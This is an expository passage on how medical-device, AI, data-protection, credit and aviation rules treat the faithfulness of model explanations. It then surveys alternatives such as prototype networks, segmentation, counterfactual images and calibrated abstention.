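None of the main rules for medical devices, credit or aviation sets a numerical threshold for an explanation's faithfulness, and some do not require an explanation at all. Regulators could require proof that an explanation is reliable before anyone acts on it.

| Rules | Is an explanation required? | Must it be accurate? | What evidence counts? |
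|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | No | The FDA recommends validating any explanation the product shows | "Appropriate testing", with no test named |
| EU AI Act | Users must be able to interpret the output; affected people can ask for an explanation in some uses, mostly outside medicine | Not as a separate requirement | The provider's technical documentation |
| EU data protection law | Yes, on request, for fully automated decisions | It must describe the procedure actually applied | The company's account, which a court or authority can check |
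| US credit law | Yes, for a refusal | Yes, it must give the reasons actually used | Any method that gives results similar to either of two official examples |
| European aviation guidance | Yes, where users or investigators need one | Yes | The applicant's own justification |

### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

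- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA first interpreted these conditions in final guidance in 2022, and that guidance drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January as final, nonbinding guidance.

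The first condition excludes any software that analyses a chest X-ray from the exemption. The FDA counts scans, microscope slides and skin photographs as medical images, along with any ordinary photograph that software analyses for a medical purpose. Software that interprets electrocardiograms is also excluded, because the waveform is a pattern.

In one of the FDA's examples, software takes a radiologist's findings, summarizes them for a report and recommends a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software. If the software also analysed the image to produce the findings, it would remain a device under the agency's oversight. Even a perfectly faithful saliency map could not change this, because the software has to meet all four conditions and a map can help only with the fourth.

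The fourth condition matters for software that works from laboratory results, symptoms and medical history. The FDA recommends that such software, or its labelling, provide:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the information the software needs as input
- a plain-language account of how the developer built the algorithm, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

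The clinician should also be able to understand how the software applied its logic to her patient, for example by seeing which guideline criteria the patient meets. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because she would probably not have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA adds that people are more likely to rely too much on automated advice when they have to act quickly.

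Most of this information describes the algorithm as a whole. A vendor might offer feature scores, such as SHAP values, to explain the recommendation for one patient, but the FDA's recommendations include no test of whether such scores are faithful. Even faithful scores can make independent review harder. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the scores identified only the patient's age, so a clinician who knew that age was unrelated to the disease might reject a correct recommendation. The clinician could check it much more easily if the software showed that the patient's blood pressure was 20 points above normal for that age.

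### What the FDA asks of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's most direct advice on saliency maps is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before marketing a device. In an appendix, the FDA warns that explainability tools and visualizations could "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design them well and validate them for their intended users. It therefore advises manufacturers to validate them "through appropriate testing", but does not name a test or say what result would be good enough.

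The guidance was still a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the FDA's B-list, for guidance it intends to publish as resources permit. Even the final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended but not required.

The draft also asks for transparency, which the FDA defines as clearly communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design, in a form that people can understand and act on. A manufacturer could do this by describing the training data, the results in different groups of patients and the known limitations, without providing heatmaps or other explanations of individual predictions. Two sets of principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators, in 2021 and 2024, have a similar emphasis. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that these principles are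 not binding either.

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling explain any visualization that adds context to the output, such as a heatmap. If users can turn the heatmap on and off, the manufacturer should describe how this might affect their decisions. The FDA also suggests testing whether users consistently understand the information and apply it correctly. Such a test could reveal confusion like that of the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study, but it would not detect an unfaithful map that clinicians interpreted as the manufacturer intended.

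The draft mentions that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. Willingness to use a device, like trust in saliency maps, does not show that people make better decisions.

#### Reader studies and acceptance criteria

The main evidence for devices that help clinicians interpret images usually comes from reader studies, which the FDA describes as comparing clinicians' performance with and without the device. This comparison shows whether the whole product helps, which is what the agency needs to know before allowing it onto the market. It cannot isolate the effect of the saliency map unless the study also includes a group of clinicians who see the prediction without the map.

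The draft is much more specific about diagnostic accuracy than about explanations. Manufacturers should set the criteria for success in advance and account for statistical uncertainty, usually with a 95% confidence interval, so an average above the goal is generally not enough.

The same approach would work for a saliency map. A manufacturer could set a goal that the map's brightest point fall on the lesion in at least 80% of cases. If it does so on 85 of 100 films, the confidence interval is about 77% to 91%, and the product fails because the true rate could be below 80%. If it does so on 850 of 1,000 films, the interval is about 83% to 87%, and the product passes. The manufacturer could use a similar criterion for faithfulness, such as how often covering the highlighted region lowers the prediction more than covering another region of the same size. The FDA does not call for either kind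 of criterion in its advice on explanations.

Lago and colleagues' scorecard could provide some of the missing information. Besides test results, it lists the attribution method and software version, the intended users and task, the method's assumptions, and the cases in which it is known to fail. A hospital could use the known failures to decide when to ignore the map. However, the scorecard is a research proposal by FDA scientists, not agency policy.

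### How often cleared products offer explanations

Many imaging products on the US market provide no explanation. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined the public summaries of 104 products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. All use deep learning or similar techniques to help interpret medical images. Offering no explanation was more common than offering any one type. Products that did offer one usually marked a location on the image, such as with a box or heatmap. Five products described features of the finding in words, five gave measurements such as its size, and one showed similar cases. No product showed how the image would have to change to reverse the prediction.

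The main reason is that 59% of the products were for triage. Triage products flag urgent scans so that a clinician can read them sooner. Under the federal rule that defines this type of software, as published by FindLaw, it does not mark, highlight or direct users' attention to a specific location in the image, so a triage product that displayed a heatmap would fall outside the definition. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage products, so they alerted users without indicating where the bleeding might be.

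Under the rule, an alert means only that the scan should be read soon, and the main study for clearance measures how well the software performs on its own. If the software also marks a location, the vendor is making a further claim that needs separate evidence.

In *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), the FDA moved software that marks possible breast cancers, lung nodules and tooth decay for clinicians from its highest risk class to the middle one. Manufacturers must notify the agency before marketing this software and meet special controls. The marks are the software's main output, so they must be in the right place but need not reflect how the model produced its result.

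McNamara and colleagues counted location marks as explanations because they were interested in what the clinician sees. Their survey therefore does not show how many products use Grad-CAM or another attribution method, and there could be far fewer of these than products that mark a location. The survey also ended in October 2023 and left out categories of image-processing products not specifically intended to help detect or diagnose disease.

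### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI-enabled medical device is generally high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software for assessing people's creditworthiness is also high-risk, because the Act lists that use in an annex. Three articles deal with explanations:

| Article | Who benefits | What it requires | Does it reach medical devices? |
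|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organization using the system | A system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, with instructions on its accuracy and limitations | Yes, if high-risk |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system | A design that lets them interpret the output correctly, recognize over-reliance and override the system | Yes, if high-risk |
| 86 | A person affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Generally not |

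Article 13 requires a system's instructions to state how accurate the system is and, "where applicable", to describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. It does not require a saliency map, and the Act does not separately require a figure for the accuracy of the explanations. A provider could therefore report an excellent AUROC without reporting whether the heatmaps are faithful.

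Article 14 is more directly relevant. It requires that people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, and it mentions interpretation tools as one way of helping them. A misleading saliency map would make correct interpretation harder, so a regulator could reasonably object to one, but the article contains no test for identifying such a map. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the risk of relying too much on the system, a risk that a convincing map may increase.

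Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation only for uses listed in the Act's high-risk annex. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* concludes that the right does not apply to medical devices. This is correct for a typical radiology product, which is high-risk because of device law rather than the annex. However, the annex includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a triage product might be covered even if it is also a medical device. Where the right applies, the article requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which a hospital could give without a saliency map.

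Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as credit-scoring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. Providers could use the time to agree on a standard test for explanations, but the postponement does not require them to.

### The 2025 ruling on automated credit scores

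The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it.

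The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computing step is not enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

The word "actually" means that the explanation must in substance be faithful, although the Court did not use that term. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would not be enough. The Court did not specify a test or an acceptable error rate. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

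Many attribution methods do not provide the kind of information the Court suggested. In the earlier example of a lender's model, the attribution for an applicant's credit history did not show whether another year of it would help or harm her. To tell her what would have changed the decision, the lender has to change her data and run the model again. This is easy for a few items such as income and existing debts, but much harder for an image because of the problems with altered regions described earlier.

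The ruling has limited reach in medicine because it concerns decisions made entirely by automated means. A patient would not normally have this right if a radiologist examined the film and made the diagnosis herself. The right could apply if a clinic automatically refused appointments based on a model's score.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law has the most detailed rules on the accuracy of the reasons given for a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to identify the main factors behind the refusal, so the lender cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards.

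The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The rule puts faithfulness above plausibility, because the lender must include a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. For example, if the age of the car an applicant wanted to buy lowered her score, the lender cannot replace that reason with a more convincing one.

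The rule does not require a full explanation. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant may therefore learn which factor mattered but not what would have changed the decision, although the Court of Justice treated the latter as useful information.

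#### Two accepted ways of choosing the reasons

For lenders that use credit scores, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other compares them with the average for all applicants. In both cases, the reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average. An invented applicant might have these points:

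| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 40 | 10 |

The main reason is her debts under the first comparison and her credit history under the second, and both answers are acceptable. The averages play the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients. The difference matters less if the lender reports both factors, but when there are many factors, the choice of average could determine which ones the applicant sees.

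A lender may use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to a test for explanations, though the commentary does not define how similar the results must be. The comparison is straightforward for a system that adds up points for each factor, but a neural network usually has no separate points to compare because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. A lender may therefore have to estimate each factor's effect with a method such as SHAP.

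In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated that lenders could not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of their models. It added in a footnote that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

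The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether the circular is still in effect before citing it as the bureau's position. A withdrawal would remove the explicit statement about validation, but the Act itself would still require specific reasons, and the commentary on Regulation B separately supports the requirement that they be accurate. A lender that cannot tell whether its explanation software identifies the right factors would still have difficulty showing that it complied.

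The circular did not prescribe a way to validate an explanation. For the applicant above, a lender could replace her debts with the average value, rerun the model and record how much her score improves, then do the same for each of the other factors. If the explanation names debts but changing them barely affects her score, the lender has good reason to doubt the explanation. Like deletion tests on images, this check could miss factors that matter only in combination and create unrealistic cases, such as an applicant with no income and a large mortgage. A lender would therefore also need to test pairs of factors and repeat the check on many applications.

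### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explanations as part of a system's design. Its March 2024 concept paper covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and sets objectives for two groups who need explanations at different times.

The first group includes engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. The company seeking approval must identify who in this group needs an explanation, why they need it and which methods will provide it. The system must also record enough data for an investigator to explain its behavior after a flight. Like the auditor of a medical model, these people can spend hours on one case and compare several methods.

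The second group is pilots, air traffic controllers and other users, who may have only seconds to use an explanation. Explanations for them must be clear, timely and suitably detailed, and must help them judge whether the system's advice is appropriate. For example, if a system recommends diverting to another airport, the pilot might need to know that a thunderstorm is the reason, but not how much each pixel of the radar image contributed. The applicant must ensure that the explanation is valid, and the system should indicate the level of confidence in its output.

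These objectives cover more than the FDA's short passage on visualizations because they tie the content and timing of an explanation to the person who needs it. They set no minimum score for validity, so an applicant has to propose its own measure and convince the agency that the result is good enough for the intended use. A saliency map of a camera image might be acceptable for helping an engineer find a fault even if it would be too slow or unreliable for a pilot during landing.

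In November 2025, EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of complying with them. It builds on the concept paper and is intended to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. This is necessary because most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft and other products under EU aviation safety law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules.

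## Alternatives to explaining a model after the fact

US regulators can clear a diagnostic product on evidence of its performance without asking how it reaches its results. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, support this approach and warn against requiring explanations before a model is used in a clinic. They doubt that current explanation methods can deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation, which means testing the model on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and then on patients from elsewhere.

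Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarize the reason for this doubt in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Explanations can help people understand a model's general behavior, but a user looking at one case often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and relies on intuition instead. For example, a radiologist who sees haze under a red patch may assume that the network detected the haze, although it could have responded to something else in the patch.

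In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations generated after the fact give only "ersatz understanding". Users think they understand the model better, but the reasons they are given may not be the ones behind the prediction. Babic and colleagues also doubt that such explanations help establish who is responsible for a mistake, because a product may contain several opaque components and an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

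Babic and colleagues describe the typical explanation as a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complex one. That is true of LIME but not of gradient maps or Grad-CAM, which are computed from the network's own weights. A gradient map gives the correct derivative, and it creates a false sense of understanding only when someone mistakes that derivative for a reason for the prediction.

Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to prescription drugs, which many doctors prescribe without knowing the trial results because they trust the regulator's review. But they report that most AI devices had reached the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product, usually without a clinical trial. They therefore want more trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. They also suggest letting users rerun a model with different inputs.

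### What validation leaves out

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can have both. They accept that explanations cannot replace validation, but point out that trials often enroll unrepresentative patients, go out of date and cost a lot. An explanation could help developers discard an implausible model before they pay for a trial.

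Validation results are also averages. Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 films, but on only 20 of the 40 that came from a portable machine. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the portable films. A breakdown by machine would reveal the problem, but only if somebody had recorded which machine took each film. Testing at another hospital can also miss a failure, as it did with the COVID-19 networks, because the new data may contain the same shortcut.

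A clinician who knows only that a model is 95% accurate can't check how it reached its prediction for a particular patient. If the software shows that it relied on the patient's body mass index and blood glucose, she can judge whether that is sensible, and she might notice that it gave no weight to a laboratory result that worries her. Cinà and colleagues concede that this works much better for health records than for images. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, and nobody knows whether the network detects the same thing in a highlighted area that the viewer sees there.

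This reply answers Ghassemi and colleagues most directly, but it offers little support for saliency maps. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, also defend explanations made after the fact as useful but not a "silver bullet". The benefit to clinicians remains largely untested, even for tabular data. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found no study using SHAP, LIME or similar methods that had thoroughly validated the explanations with clinicians.

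### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should replace opaque models with ones that people can follow. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, because people could use the explanation to make the predictions. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users don't know which ones. She adds that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same.

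Many people assume that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin's main counterexample is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
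- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The shorter model is also easier to use correctly. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields. She reasons that if the data allow many models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them are probably simple. She calls the set of all such models the Rashomon set. She offers this argument as a reason to look for a simple model, not as proof that one exists. The variety of models in the Rashomon set also explains why two equally accurate networks can need different saliency maps.

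She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require vendors of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are, which would be easier to apply to imaging. She acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computing, effort and expertise to build.

Babic and colleagues agree that simple models can do as well as more complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, but expect them to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. They would accept lower accuracy where fairness is the main concern, such as when a hospital has a limited number of dialysis machines and must decide who gets one.

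### How a prototype network reaches a prediction

For images, Rudin's example is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. The best-known version, ProtoPNet, works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid, with a list of features at each position.
2. During training, the network learns several prototypes for each class. Each prototype ends up equal to the feature list of a patch in a real training image, so the software can display that patch.
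3. For a new image, the network measures the distance $d$ between each position and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant:

$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

4. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
5. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7 and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. Suppose a chest film has similarities of 4.1 and 2.0 to two pneumothorax prototypes, and 1.5 and 0.8 to two normal ones. If each prototype counts only towards its own class, with a weight of 1, the class scores are 6.1 and 2.3. Softmax then gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.98.

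In a prototype network, the similarity scores on the screen are guaranteed to be the numbers the network added up. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from. They can still learn shortcuts. For example, one prototype might be a chest drain. But the number of prototypes is fixed, so an auditor can look through all of them before the hospital uses the model on patients.

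### When the displayed match misleads

The network's measure of similarity also has to agree with people's, or the displayed match will mean something different to the viewer. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with three ProtoPNets trained on photographs of 200 bird species.

In the first experiment, researchers altered parts of a photograph by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel, too little for a person to notice. The network had matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head, but after the change it found an even closer match on the bird's stomach, though it still named the right species.

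The second experiment is closer to ordinary hospital conditions. The team heavily compressed the training images of 100 species as JPEG files and left the others unchanged, as might happen when data come from several sources. Compressed test images closely matched the prototypes, but the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people, matched far less well. The networks had partly learned to recognize compression, and their accuracy fell when the test images were uncompressed. The display did not reveal this, because it showed one bird's wing next to another's.

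If one hospital supplied most of the pneumothorax films and compressed them differently, a prototype network could make the same mistake while displaying two convincing rims of air. The mistake would also be harder to spot on an X-ray than in a photo of a bird. Hoffmann and colleagues give examples but no failure rate, so they show that the display can mislead but not how often it does. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

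The box that ProtoPNet draws on an image may also leave out something the network used. It surrounds the positions with the top 5% of similarity values, but each position depends on a much larger area of the image. *This actually looks like that* (2024) says that all prototype networks derived from ProtoPNet probably share this problem, and proposes a design called Proto-BagNets to address it. The method in *This Looks Like Those* (2023) instead displays several patches for each prototype. If all of them contain a drain and only some contain a rim of air, the viewer can guess that the prototype represents the drain.

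### Whether simpler models are better

A simple model can predict a disease well without describing what causes it. Rudin claims only that many models fit the data about equally well, not that nature is simple. If they do, we cannot tell from the data alone whether the simple model uses the features that matter, and a doctor could mistake a short rule for a causal account. Mattioli and Pelillo discuss the philosopher Ren Zong Qiu's view that most diseases arise from a web of genetic, environmental, social and behavioural causes. A model with three rules might predict heart disease well and leave out most of these causes.

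In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work on new patients, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it. He compares explanations made after the fact, interpretable design, and reliabilism (here, trusting a model because it has proved reliable), and finds interpretable design the most promising.

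On this view, an interpretable model could be worth using even if it were less accurate. Suppose an opaque model is right in 92% of cases and clinicians catch 10% of its errors, while an interpretable model is right in 90% of cases and clinicians catch 40% of its errors. If clinicians never reject a correct prediction, the final accuracy is 92.8% with the opaque model and 94% with the interpretable one. But whether clinicians catch more errors with interpretable models is an open question. The kidney-disease review found that studies of interpretable models generally had not tested whether the models changed clinicians' decisions.

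*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 18.8% of studies included any kind of explanation. Those studies had an average Dice score, which measures overlap with the true tumour outline, of 0.916, compared with 0.891 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.498). The review takes this as a sign that explanations need not reduce performance. But most of the explanations were Grad-CAM maps, which leave the trained network unchanged, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of models that are interpretable by design.

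### Six levels of explanation

Arends and colleagues, who tested 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms, propose six levels of explanation. They place heatmaps at level 1 and describe counterfactuals and prototypes as routes to levels 2 and 3. The other placements in the last column of the table are not their own but follow from their definitions. The P waves, PR intervals and ST segments mentioned in the table are parts of the trace of a heartbeat.

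| Level | Example | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No explanation | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" | Calibrated confidence |
| 1: Localization | Heatmap over the P wave in one lead | Saliency maps, detection and segmentation networks |
| 2: Feature modulation | Shortening the PR interval raises confidence in a normal rhythm | Counterfactuals, prototypes |
| 3: Named features | "ST-segment elevation in V2" | Counterfactuals and prototypes, if clinicians can name what they show |
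| 4: Causal reasoning | Why a pattern of ST changes suggests a heart attack | None of those discussed here |
| 5: Expert-level explanation | The same, combined with the patient's history and the literature | None of those discussed here |

A heatmap that highlights the T wave, the wave at the end of a heartbeat, does not show whether the wave's height, shape or timing affected the model's prediction. In an earlier study cited by Arends and colleagues, clinicians rated the usefulness of such maps at an average of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

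The levels describe how much information an explanation gives the user, not how reliable it is, so an accurate probability at level 0 is safer than a made-up explanation at level 5. Arends and colleagues did not test counterfactuals or prototypes, and they note that both are only as reliable as the models behind them.

### Networks that output a location

A detection network draws a box around a finding, and a segmentation network outlines it. Either can replace a saliency map for locating lesions. In the study by Arun and colleagues, a segmentation network located pneumothorax nearly twice as well as the best saliency method. The location is the network's output, so a vendor can compare it directly with experts' markings and guarantee a maximum rate of missed lesions for a given population.

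The outline does not explain a diagnosis that comes from a separate classifier. On the imagined pneumothorax film, a segmentation network could correctly outline the rim of air while the classifier still depended on the drain. The vendor therefore also needs to guarantee that the diagnosis depends on the outline. It could do this by computing the diagnosis from the outline alone, for example by reporting a pneumothorax whenever the outlined area exceeds a set size.

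The segmentation network may still use the drain as a shortcut to locate the region it draws. Testing it on untreated patients, who have no drain, would show whether it does.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a version of the patient's own image, changed just enough to alter the prediction. Mattioli and Pelillo describe GANterfactual, which slightly alters chest X-rays so that a pneumonia detector would give a different diagnosis. They consider this more informative than a heatmap because it shows what kind of change would matter. GANterfactual's developers tested it on people without medical expertise, so radiologists might respond differently. Arends and colleagues report that generative models have produced changes to electrocardiograms that cardiologists can recognize, such as a different T-wave shape.

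Anyone who can run the model can check that the altered image changes the prediction. The image must also be realistic and contain no unnecessary changes. A generative network that has mostly seen drains together with pneumothoraces may remove both at once, and the viewer would naturally attribute the changed prediction to the pneumothorax. Separate edits to the imagined film would show her that the model relies on the drain, because removing only the pneumothorax leaves the probability at 0.95, while removing only the drain lowers it to 0.10.

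Rudin has a different objection. In her example, a loan applicant would have qualified with \$1,000 less debt. But the smallest change that reverses a decision can differ from person to person, and it does not tell the user how to account for information the model never received. A doctor who knows a patient has just had lung surgery would still have to guess how much that should change the model's estimate.

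### Calibrated confidence and abstention

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. A hospital can then let the model abstain, leaving the cases below a chosen confidence to a radiologist. An invented model might give these results on 1,000 films:

| Confidence | Films | Errors |
|---|---|---|
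| 98% | 500 | 10 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 |

If the model reads every film, it gets 10% wrong. If it abstains on the last group, it reads 800 films and gets 40 wrong, or 5%. If it also abstains on the middle group, the error rate falls to 2%, but radiologists have to read half the films without its help.

This guarantees an error rate for the cases where the model makes a prediction, which is close to what a clinician needs to know when deciding whether to accept one. The guarantee doesn't explain the prediction, and it holds on average, not for every kind of patient. A network that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax could be confident and well calibrated at a hospital where nearly every patient with the condition has a drain, and still miss the few who don't have one.

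A hospital also needs a guarantee that the calibration holds for its own patients. If the model's confidence was 98% on 500 films at a new hospital but it got 50 wrong, its error rate would be 10%, five times the 2% implied by its confidence. The model's confidence may not fall when the patients change. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2020 study of tabular medical data, which concluded that uncertainty estimates do not reliably identify patients unlike those in the training data. The hospital would therefore have to check the calibration on its own labelled cases, and repeat the check when its scanners or patients change.

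Developers can combine calibration with counterfactuals. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* describes software that gives a heart-attack patient's calibrated risk and how much each feature contributed to it. After the clinician chooses a recovery plan, the software generates altered versions of the patient's data and calculates a new risk for each. The paper notes that this shows the plan's effect on the model's output. Even a well-calibrated model can be wrong about the effect of a treatment, because calibration only shows that its predicted risks match the outcomes patients actually had. If patients who exercise have fewer second heart attacks partly because they were healthier to begin with, the software will overstate how much exercise would help.
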